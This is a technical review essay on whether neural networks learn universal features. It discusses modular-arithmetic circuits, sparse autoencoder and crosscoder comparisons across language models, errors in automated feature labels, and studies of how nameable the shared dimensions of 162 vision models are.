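McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unite the addition networks with Stander's card-shuffling networks through "approximate cosets". For modular addition, an approximate coset is any run of neighbouring numbers on the circle, once the numbers are in the order that suits the neuron's frequency. This template is broad enough to fit any neuron that follows a single wave, because such a neuron is automatically positive on such a run. Finding approximate cosets therefore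 adds little to the finding that the neurons follow waves. Their prediction that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus was a better test, and their experiments supported it.

Researchers can miss a familiar mechanism when they search for it with a template that doesn't suit the task. Earlier researchers looked for frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication and reported that the networks used all of them, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relates such a network to the clock by relabelling each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, so multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents. The same calculation looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order.

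Researchers can check for this by trying more than one template. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) measured the structure of networks during training twice, once with the representations of the group being learned and once with those of a cyclic group of the same size. It also applied each measurement to 200 untrained networks to see how much structure would appear by chance.

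The most useful tests were those where the competing accounts predicted different results. Checking whether the scores depended on a − b distinguished the pizza formula from the clock formula, and the shape formed by whole groups of neurons then showed how much the two kinds of network had in common. For S₅, replacing negative sums with their absolute values gave weak evidence for cosets over matrix multiplication. The verified bounds gave the clearest result, and only they showed how many networks still lacked an adequate explanation.

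## Sparse autoencoders compared across models

Polysemantic neurons can hide features that two language models share. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate those features before comparing the models, and they can train the autoencoders without choosing which features to look for. Sparse autoencoders are therefore the main alternative to targeted search in language models.

### Training a dictionary

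A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a model's activations x for one token and calculates a coefficient for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. The decoder then reconstructs x as x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

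‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

As in Olshausen and Field's method for image patches, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active entries. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a larger error. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds them with coefficients of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. One with the direction (0.6, 0.8) uses a single coefficient of 5. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it if this combination is common. The single direction is correct if the model uses (0.6, 0.8) for one feature, but not if the model has two features that often occur together.

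### Transformers and Mambas

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer.

The team trained a separate autoencoder on the activations after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, each with 24,576 entries for 768 activations. They ran both models on a million tokens and recorded each Pythia entry's highest correlation with any Mamba entry in any layer, using the same correlation that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons. To judge the result, the team repeated the comparison with three other dictionaries.

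| Dictionary compared with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random dictionary, equally large and sparse | below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from a different seed | 0.725 |
| Second dictionary for the same Pythia | 0.806 |

More than a quarter of Pythia's entries had a match in Mamba above 0.95, and over 55 percent had one above 0.7. Neurons matched much less closely, with an average of 0.291. Matches tended to be at the same relative depth, so an entry from Pythia's layer 4 typically matched one from around Mamba's layer 8.

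In the last row of the table, retraining the dictionary on an unchanged model already lowers the average from 1 to 0.806, which limits what the other rows can show. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by only another 0.044. Retraining the dictionary therefore accounts for about three fifths of the gap between Mamba and a perfect match.

Wang and colleagues also subtracted each entry's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was under 0.05 in either direction for more than 60 percent of entries, so the architecture made little difference to how well most entries matched. Wang and colleagues concluded that these features are consistently present in both architectures, but a small difference doesn't establish that, because an entry whose best correlation is only 0.15 in both comparisons also has a difference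 of zero.

The averages were similar with other texts and with a different type of autoencoder, and higher (0.792) for models with 2.8 billion parameters. They were lower for RWKV, an architecture that combines ideas from transformers and older recurrent networks. The average was 0.61 when matching Pythia's entries to RWKV's, and only 0.49 in the other direction.

### Entries without a match

Simpler entries tended to match better. Wang and colleagues inspected many pairs by hand and asked GPT-4o to rate each entry's complexity from the ten passages that activated it most. Entries with correlations near 1 usually responded to single tokens, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex entries mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. One Pythia entry responded to kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and hymns, and its closest match in Mamba responded to words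 connected with books, videos and events. Two entries can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation.

Entries with a correlation below 0.2 were mostly impossible to interpret, with no visible pattern in the texts that activated them. The team considered them meaningless and suggested they might be noise from training the autoencoder or the model. They could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a low correlation might mean either that the feature was missing or that it was too abstract for the measure.

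This is the most direct evidence so far on whether features that people can't describe recur less often than others. In these dictionaries they clearly do, but an unreadable entry may not be a feature of the model at all. One test would be whether the unreadable entries reappear in the second dictionary for the same Pythia. Those that do are more likely to be real features that Mamba lacks, while the rest reflect the autoencoder more than either model.

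Average scores also depend on the mix of simple and complex entries. The average was higher for matching Mamba's entries to Pythia's (0.74) than for the reverse, which the team attributed to Mamba's larger share of simple entries. A dictionary with more single-token entries will make two models look more alike even if their complex features have nothing in common.

In the same paper, the team searched specifically for an induction circuit in Mamba because the circuit is simple and well studied. They replaced parts of the model's computation with values from a text where the token to be copied was different, and found that one layer's running state mattered far more than any other layer's. They concluded that Mamba uses the same induction algorithm as a transformer, except that it stores the information about a pair of tokens one position late, at the token after the pair. This targeted search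 revealed a difference that the broader method of matching entries by correlation had missed.

### Feature spaces and word lists

Two dictionaries might also arrange their entries in similar ways. For example, the directions for "king" and "queen" might be about as far apart in one model as in another, even though the models use different axes. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in pairs of related models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families:

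1. They ran both models on the same text, usually 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and paired each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activations correlated with it most.
2. They discarded pairs that they considered unsuitable.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using two measures that ignore rotation.
4. They compared these scores with the scores of random pairings.

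The first measure, SVCCA, keeps the main directions of variation in each set and finds the weighted combinations of them that correlate best between the two sets. The second, RSA, calculates the distance between every pair of entries within each dictionary and correlates the two lists of distances. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA gave 0.195, against about 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but the low RSA score means the distances are only loosely correlated.

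These scores cover only a selected minority of entries. Lan and colleagues removed pairs if one of the tokens that activated them most was a space, a line break, a padding token or a common punctuation mark. They also required the two entries to share at least one of their top five tokens, and removed pairs where several entries had the same partner. About 10 to 30 percent of pairs remained. In the comparison of layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 4,796 of 32,768 (15 percent) remained.

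The researchers say that the discarded pairs greatly reduced the scores, possibly because the pairs were poor matches. But they also acknowledge that an entry active on an exclamation mark may represent something from earlier in the sentence, such as a name or a kind of food. A list of top tokens would not show this. The filter therefore removes many entries that would be hard to name, and the high scores come from entries that respond most to ordinary words.

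In a second set of experiments, Lan and colleagues chose the entries by topic. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words related to concepts such as emotions, removed ambiguous words by hand, and selected entries whose top tokens included a word from these lists. The table gives the SVCCA scores for the two Pythia layers above.

| Concept | Pairs | Score | Score with pairs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
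| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

All six scores are well above those for shuffled pairs. In a comparison of two Gemma models, every group except countries passed the same test (countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, P = 0.07).

The groups include at most 361 different pairs, because the calendar words are a subset of the time words. That is under 8 percent of the pairs that survived the filter and about 1 percent of the dictionary. The labels are also rough. In both models, "free" was at least as common among the top tokens as any other "emotion" word, though it may often have had nothing to do with feelings.

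The experiment also can't show that groups with a shared meaning are more alike than other groups. Showing this would require comparing them with equally large groups of well-correlated pairs chosen without regard to meaning, which Lan and colleagues suggest for future work.

Their results therefore depend on words chosen by people to different degrees. Pairing entries by their activations requires no such words, scoring whole layers requires a short list of tokens to exclude, and scoring concepts depends entirely on the word lists. The team concludes that models share some features in the weak sense of universality, while many parts of the dictionaries do not match. Some of those mismatches may come from the autoencoders, since two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70M scored only 0.376 on average.

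### Dictionaries trained on several models

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, encodes the activations of two models into one set of coefficients and has a separate decoder for each model. Every entry thus has a direction in model A and another in model B. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, researchers can classify an entry by the relative lengths of these directions:

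R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the entry, and a value near 1 that only A does.

This ratio tends to make models look too similar. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard transformer with a separately trained one that sends each token through only some of its components. The crosscoder classified 18,940 entries as shared and 910 as specific to the second model, and the paper concludes that the standard method overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. Some of the "shared" entries pointed in opposite directions in the two models. By itself this is weak evidence against a match, because separately trained models need not use the same axes. But it does show that the ratio is a weak test of similarity, since two directions can have equal lengths without representing the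 same thing.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one remedy, which reserves a tenth of the dictionary for shared entries. These must have the same direction in both models and receive a smaller sparsity penalty, so they represent the most obvious common structure and leave the other entries to capture differences. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may also make the opposite error, treating one abstract feature as two if each model responds most strongly to different examples of it.

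In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a shared dictionary for several vision models. Their autoencoder takes activations from any one of the models and is trained to reconstruct the activations of all of them. A dictionary entry that helps reconstruct every model's activations reduces the total error more than an entry that helps with only one model, so training favours common features. *SPARC* extends the idea to models that handle both images and text.

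Joint training is useful for finding candidate universal features without naming them in advance, but it is a poor way to measure what share of features is universal, because the method is biased toward shared features from the start. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for language models from different families, appropriately claims only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models it tested. It treats the idea that models converge on related representations as background.

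### What the autoencoder tends to find

Researchers who drop their hypothesis still bring assumptions with them, as Yanai and Lercher's critics argued. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that this is true of many features but not of all features in every model. For example, several language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. An autoencoder can describe a circle only through separate directions and cannot record that December is next to January.

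The sparsity penalty can also distort entries. Sharkey and colleagues describe an entry for words beginning with "e" that is inactive on "elephant", because "elephant" has its own entry. The penalty is lower when one entry is active instead of two, so the general entry learns an exception. Another model's dictionary might have different exceptions, which would lower the correlation between the two models' entries for the same feature.

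The reconstruction term favours common and strongly represented features. If a feature appears with strength a on a share q of tokens, and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, leaving it out adds about q·a² to the average error. For a feature of strength 1, this is 0.01 if it appears on one token in 100, but only 0.0001 if it appears on one in 10,000. An autoencoder with a limited number of entries will usually use them for the more common features. For example, dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had one.

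Bigger dictionaries reduce this problem but don't remove it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a dictionary with about 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought a complete one would need to be orders of magnitude larger.

Information that the dictionary leaves out can greatly affect the model's predictions. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10 percent of the computing power. Much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activations by a linear formula, so it isn't just random noise. A study that matches every entry between two dictionaries could therefore still miss a substantial part of what the models compute.

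### Features that are computed but weakly represented

A network may rely equally on two features but represent one much more strongly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer depended on a simple linear feature of the inputs and the other on a complicated non-linear one. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even on new inputs, and it read both answers from the same layer in the same way. Yet the linear feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in that layer's activations, and the non-linear feature only about 5 percent. Even the neurons that carried information about the non-linear feature usually responded more to the linear one.

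Comparisons between networks can be misleading. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other reason is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, the exclusive-or function is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might compute it by subtracting a neuron for "both" from a neuron for "at least one". Another might add a neuron for "only the first" to a neuron for "only the second".

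| Inputs | "At least one", "both" | "Only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two neurons in the first network have the same activations for inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, and those in the second have the same activations for 0, 0 and 1, 1. So no formula can fully convert either pattern into the other, although both networks give the same answer.

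The experiment did not use sparse autoencoders, but they should also favour high-variance features because they minimise squared error. The experiment also suggests another explanation for the Mamba results. Complex features may match less well because models compute them differently, rather than because one model lacks them. In that case, a low correlation would count against strong universality but would be little evidence for or against the weak form.

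### Labels that don't fit

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries per layer, so researchers usually have another language model label them. Almost any entry can get a label this way, so we can't tell from a fully labelled dictionary what share of its entries people could accurately name.

Ronge and colleagues tested such labels in public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and some worked well. An entry in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model write about coffee. Entries for regret, for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also behaved as described.

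Other labels were misleading. An entry in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". An entry labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

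They also found five entries about coffee in layer 18 and chose ten terms to suit each label. The entry with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. Matching entries between models by label could therefore pair a concept with a string of letters, or miss two entries that do the same thing. Matching by activation avoids this mistake, though the matched pairs may still get the wrong names afterwards.

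The "coff" entry is easy to name after testing it on the word "coffins". Its label was wrong because the labelling model described a concept instead of a spelling. This bias towards concepts makes dictionaries look more like human vocabulary than they are.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to warn against hasty generalisation and acknowledge that the examples are not representative. Published successes, such as Anthropic's well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature, are not representative either. A random sample of features, including the failures, would better show how often labels are right.

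### Mechanisms that nobody had anticipated

Sparse autoencoders have also revealed things that researchers were not looking for. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used dictionary entries in place of attention heads and neurons as the parts of a circuit. They measured the importance of an entry by changing its value and recording the effect on the model's output. To estimate this effect for many entries at once, they used

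effect ≈ (slope of the output with respect to a) × (a′ − a)

where a is the entry's value on the original text and a′ its value on an altered text, such as one with "teachers" instead of "teacher". They kept the reconstruction errors in the circuit as separate parts, so that the unexplained remainder would stay visible.

They found some of the behaviours in Pythia-70M automatically, by grouping examples from a large body of text, for instance according to how each example would change the model in training. They then computed a circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits. One group contained sequences that count upwards, such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Its circuit combined two mechanisms, although counting upwards had looked like a single behaviour. Some features promoted the next item in any series. Others were narrow induction features, which recognised that a word such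 as "Step" had been followed by 3 and copied the 3, so that the first kind could turn it into a 4. The circuit for another group, in which the model predicted "to" before a verb, also combined two mechanisms.

A search for induction heads or successor heads would probably have found one half of the counting mechanism and missed how the halves fit together. The method also found induction and succession without a targeted search, as Wang's map of GPT-2 did for induction heads.

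Human descriptions of entries can be useful too. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. A person examined the 67 entries in the Pythia classifier's circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, which would have been very unlikely if the descriptions were usually wrong.

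The discoveries about counting and "to" each come from one model, so they are not yet evidence of universality. They are also a small selection, because the team published all the circuits from the automatic groups without labels and explained only a few in the paper. A mechanism that nobody could describe would have remained in the collection without comment.

### The preferences that remain

A study of universality that doesn't look for particular features has a defined set of features against which to count matches. Wang and colleagues could report how well every entry in a dictionary matched across models, including the entries nobody could interpret. Counting curve detectors or induction heads produces no comparable list of failures. Comparing dictionaries can include features without names, but it still misses any that the dictionary leaves out.

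The features that people can easily name probably overlap a good deal with those that are easy to extract with a sparse autoencoder and match across models. A feature that responds to a single common word is easier to name, extract and match by correlation than a rare or complex one. Data-driven discovery may therefore overstate the universality of some of the same features as a targeted search, even when nobody has chosen them. Filters and labels then add a direct preference for human concepts, which researchers could measure by reporting each score with and without them.

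## How nameable the shared dimensions of 162 vision models are

Researchers can measure how nameable a network's features are by comparing each one with a list of concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this for individual units in convolutional networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Roth and colleagues reversed the order by first measuring how widely each of 8,100 dimensions recurs across 162 models and then asking people whether they could see what it represents.

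### Units scored against a list of concepts

Bau and colleagues scored how closely each unit's activity aligned with each concept in a broad, labelled set of visual concepts. A unit that was active on dogs and little else would score highly for "dog". They gave each unit with a recognisable meaning a label for an object, part, scene, texture, material or colour. They used the same method for every network, so they could compare networks with different training tasks, starting weights, depths and widths.

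Such a comparison can also miss features that the list of concepts doesn't cover. A high-low frequency detector would probably fit none of the six kinds of concept well, so it wouldn't be labelled correctly even if every network had such a detector. The share of labelled units is therefore closer to an estimate of p, the nameable share in the recurrence formula, than to an estimate of how much of a network recurs elsewhere.

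Bau and colleagues also compared units with random combinations of units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), and found the units significantly easier to interpret. This control matters because a long enough list of labels will contain something that roughly fits almost any direction. If random directions had done as well as real units, the labels would have reflected the list more than the networks.

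### Fifty dimensions for each model

Mahner and colleagues used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection with 12 pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object. Their models included convolutional networks and transformers, and had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. For each model, they recorded the activations in the penultimate layer and calculated how similar each pair of images was:

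Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here zᵢ is the list of activations for image i, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two images with identical activations have a similarity of 1, and two with very different activations have a similarity near 0.

They then approximated each model's table of similarities with a much smaller table, W:

S ≈ WWᵀ, where no entry of W is negative

W has a row for each image and a column for each of the model's 50 dimensions. Each entry is a loading, which measures how strongly an image belongs to a dimension. To get the similarity of two images, one multiplies their loadings on each dimension and adds up the products. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, one for animals and one for brown things. A brown dog has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3, a white cat 0.9 and 0, and a brown chair 0 and 0.6. The dog's similarity to the cat is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and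 its similarity to the chair is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Since no loading is negative, one dimension can't cancel out another. Each dimension therefore tends to pick out images that have something in common, which makes it easier to interpret.

### Matching and the baseline

To compare two dimensions from different models, the team used the squared cosine of the angle between their lists of loadings:

s = (w · w′)² / (‖w‖² ‖w′‖²)

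The score s is 1 if two dimensions have proportional loadings on every image. It is 0.5 if one dimension loads equally on dogs and cats and the other only on dogs, with as many dogs as cats. The score can therefore drop by half because two models divide the same animals differently.

For each pair of models, an algorithm matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of the other, choosing the matching with the highest total score. Without the one-to-one rule, 43 percent of dimensions would never have been another dimension's best match, while others would have been the best match for several. The rule made little difference to the results, since the scores with and without it correlated at 0.978.

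Even unrelated dimensions overlap somewhat when all loadings are positive. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the images in one model's table, which left its loadings intact but attached them to the wrong pictures, and matched the dimensions again. They did this 1,000 times and took as the baseline, a, the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled matches exceeded. The universality of a dimension is its average adjusted score over the other 161 models:

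U = (1/161) Σ max(0, (s − a)/(1 − a))

With a raw score of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1, for example, a match would contribute 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated factorisations of one unchanged model agreed at a median of 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64 percent of what the method could be expected to give. The score is an average, so a dimension could score 0.5 by having a perfect counterpart in half of the models or a mediocre one in all of them.

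Trained models scored 0.196 on average. Random noise scored 0.030 and dimensions computed directly from the pixels scored 0.031, so the trained models do not share dimensions simply because they all received the same pictures. Untrained networks scored 0.223 among themselves, which means that networks can share dimensions without having learned anything. These dimensions are different from the ones trained models share, since untrained networks scored only 0.047 against trained ones.

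### What people saw in the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and chose one representative from each. Online participants saw the 64 images with the highest loadings on a dimension, with at most one image of each kind of object. They decided whether the images shared a concept ("semantic"), a property such as colour or texture ("visual"), both, or neither. The team kept 432 participants after excluding those who failed an attention check.

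The label "neither" was given to 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 percent were labelled "semantic" or "both". The share labelled "visual" hardly changed with universality.

Participants agreed most reliably on the label "neither", but someone might still be able to name a dimension that received it. A session of 18 grids took about six minutes, or 20 seconds per grid. High-low frequency detectors, which at first puzzled their discoverers, would probably have failed this test too. When participants disagreed about a visual dimension, dissenters from the majority most often chose "neither", which suggests that people can easily miss a subtle texture. The experiment therefore measured what people can name at a glance, and the 78 percent figure would probably be lower if they had studied the grids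 carefully.

Language models were not a good substitute for the participants. Three models described each grid, and two others converted the descriptions into the four labels the participants had used. The resulting labels agreed with the human majority for only 52 percent of dimensions. For one dimension with a universality of 0.01, all ten participants chose "neither". Two of the three model descriptions also gave no common theme, but the third described many of the images as emphasising a single colourful subject.

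### Measures that need no raters

The photographs in THINGS come sorted by kind of object, so the team could also check how closely a dimension follows those kinds without asking anyone. Category consistency is the share of a dimension's variance that lies between categories:

η² = SS_between / SS_total

SS_total is the sum of squared differences between each image's loading and the overall average. SS_between is the same sum with each loading replaced by its category's average. If two dogs have loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 and two cups have 0.1 and 0.3, the overall average is 0.5 and the category averages are 0.8 and 0.2. SS_between is then 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 and SS_total is 0.40, so η² is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. A dimension with random loadings would have an η² of about 0.08 on THINGS.

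Category consistency correlated with universality at 0.63 across all 8,100 dimensions. About 78 percent of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between categories, whereas about 71 percent in the least universal tenth was within categories, such as differences between one picture of a cup and another.

The team also tried to predict each dimension's loadings from the meanings of the category names, taken from a language model or from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. They did the same with visual properties such as brightness, contrast, edges and colour. Dimensions that the meanings predicted better tended to be more universal (correlations of 0.62 and 0.68). How well the visual properties predicted a dimension had almost no correlation with its universality (0.00 and 0.01).

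The link between names and universality holds mostly for dimensions named after kinds of object. Dimensions that follow simple visual properties can also have good names, such as "brown" or "round", but in this layer they do not recur more than others.

A dimension's universality was also almost unrelated to its importance, measured by how much worse the 50 dimensions reproduce the table of similarities without it. The correlation was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median within individual models was 0.08. The dimensions that few other models share, most of which people could not interpret, therefore contribute about as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones. A researcher who studied only nameable dimensions would miss a substantial part of that structure. This measure of importance does not establish whether the missing part also matters for the model's outputs,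 because, as Lampinen and colleagues found, a feature can account for little of the variance in a layer and still be essential to the task.

### What a search for nameable dimensions would report

If the most and least universal groups contained 100 dimensions each, then by the raters' percentages, 96 of the most universal and 22 of the least universal would be nameable. A researcher who looked only at these 118 dimensions would find that 96, or 81 percent, are universal. Of the 82 dimensions without names, only 4, or 5 percent, are universal. The true share across all 200 is 50 percent, so the researcher would overstate universality by 31 percentage points.

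The example assumes equal groups because Mahner and colleagues give the percentages for each level of universality but not the number of dimensions behind them. It also ignores dimensions of intermediate universality. The table shows how the result depends on the group sizes.

| Most universal | Least universal | Nameable dimensions that are universal | Others that are universal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
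| 100 | 100 | 96 of 118 (81%) | 4 of 82 (5%) | 50% |
| 100 | 900 | 96 of 294 (33%) | 4 of 706 (0.6%) | 10% |
| 900 | 100 | 864 of 886 (98%) | 36 of 114 (32%) | 90% |

The search overstates universality in every row, by 31, 23 and 8 points. Counting the rated dimensions would not show which row is closest to the truth, because each one represents a cluster. A dimension that recurs in 100 models should have many near-copies among the 8,100 dimensions but only one representative among the 1,059. Universal dimensions will therefore make up a smaller share of the 1,059 than of the 8,100.

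The same data also support targeted search. Nobody chose these dimensions for being familiar, and the matching used no names, yet the nameable ones recurred more often. Familiarity with common features can't explain this, because the participants judged pictures of everyday things and had no way of knowing how many models shared a dimension. So u_N seems to be higher than u_O here, and the success of searches for familiar features is not due only to where researchers looked.

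### A factorisation that favours recognisable parts

Mahner and colleagues chose a factorisation that tends to produce interpretable dimensions. They acknowledge that it can't recover features in superposition or features that encode a concept at several levels of abstraction. A different method might find features that recur across many models but don't correspond to any group of similar pictures.

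The preference for interpretable parts might contribute to the link with universality, but it can't fully explain it, since the same factorisation also produced the dimensions that people couldn't interpret. If the method reliably recovers clear groups of images and fills the remaining columns with whatever is left, those columns will be hard to name and hard to match across models. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with the uninterpretable features of their sparse autoencoders.

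There is some evidence that the leftover dimensions are not all noise. When the team repeated the factorisation of the same model, three quarters of all dimensions had an agreement of at least 0.75. Most dimensions are therefore reproducible properties of a model, probably including many that nobody could name. However, the lowest agreement was 0.23, so some of the leftover dimensions may be noise. Comparing each dimension's universality with its reproducibility would show how many.

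Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar result without the non-negative factorisation. They used principal components, on which loadings can be negative, so the components have no particular tendency to form recognisable groups. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and Bonner define the universality of a component as the average accuracy with which a weighted combination of another network's activations predicts it on new images. They examined more than 200,000 components from three sets of trained networks:

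- 20 copies of one architecture with different starting weights
- 19 architectures trained on the same task
- 9 networks with the same architecture and different tasks

In every set, most components scored near 0 and a small minority scored near 1, and both kinds appeared at every depth Chen and Bonner sampled. Scores near 1 are possible here because they predicted each component from all of another network's activations combined, whereas Mahner and colleagues required a single counterpart. Chen and Bonner also tried a one-to-one comparison and found much the same pattern.

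The finding that most components score low partly reflects the equal weight given to every component, including those that explain hardly any of a network's activity. A network could therefore share most of its activity with others even if most of its components are not shared. The shared part looks large when networks are compared with the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on how closely it resembled human brain activity.

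Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the penultimate layer of the networks trained on different tasks and used them to arrange images on a map. Pictures of animals, food and sports formed separate clusters. This supports the finding that shared dimensions carry the meaning of a scene. But the clusters come from all 100 components together, and Chen and Bonner did not ask people to name individual components, so any one of them might still be hard to describe. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Bonner is an author of both.

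### Photographs of everyday objects

A dimension in Mahner's study is a way of grouping the images in THINGS, which contains only photographs of kinds of objects we have words for. The study therefore can't show whether models also agree about medical scans or abstract patterns. This is a kind of streetlight effect, but it comes from the choice of images rather than the choice of features.

The team repeated the measurement with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The ranking of models by average universality stayed similar (a correlation of 0.81). But both image sets consist of object photographs, and a stable ranking of models does not show that nameable dimensions would still be the most universal with other kinds of images.

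A more direct check is to test whether models agree about differences within a category, such as those between one dog and another. Mahner and colleagues tried this by recomputing universality using only the 12 images in each category. The scores were almost indistinguishable from chance, which they attribute to too few images. So the study does not establish how much the models share beyond the distinctions between kinds of object.

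### Models built for human purposes

At least 64 of the 162 models had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into named categories. They do this using information from the penultimate layer, so that layer should contain dimensions for kinds of object. To check this, the team repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and collected new ratings. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between universality and the share of raters who chose each answer.

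| Layer | Average universality | Any shared property | "Semantic" or "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.377 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.349 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Late | 0.243 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate | 0.196 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The link between universality and interpretability is nearly as strong in the early layers, where raters labelled only 3 percent of dimensions as purely semantic, so it doesn't depend on the final layer's role in classification. The link with object concepts is much weaker in the early layers, so it is fair to describe universal dimensions as conceptual only in the later layers. Early layers also had the highest average universality, though each depth has its own set of dimensions for comparison.

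The mix of models still influences what can count as universal. The collection includes 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Groups of these networks had average universality scores of only 0.05 to 0.12, with the semantic tasks scoring highest. A dimension that all 25 shared perfectly and no other model had would score 24/161, or about 0.15, which is below the average for trained models. Averaging over the whole collection therefore favours dimensions found in most of the models, and most of them learned from photographs that people had chosen for their own purposes. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is biased towards tasks that people find useful.

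Their conclusion that a model's training objective does not explain its universality is too strong for these 25 networks, where the type of task accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the models' average scores. It has better support from a comparison of nine models trained on the same captioned images. Those that learned from the captions scored no higher than those that used only the images, so exposure to human language did not noticeably increase universality.

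Nine other models had received extra training to make them judge similarity more as people do. This training raised universality in eight of them, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average, so it brought most of these models closer to the rest of the collection. That would be expected if what the models have in common is also what they share with people, but also if the collection consists largely of models that people built to see things as they do.

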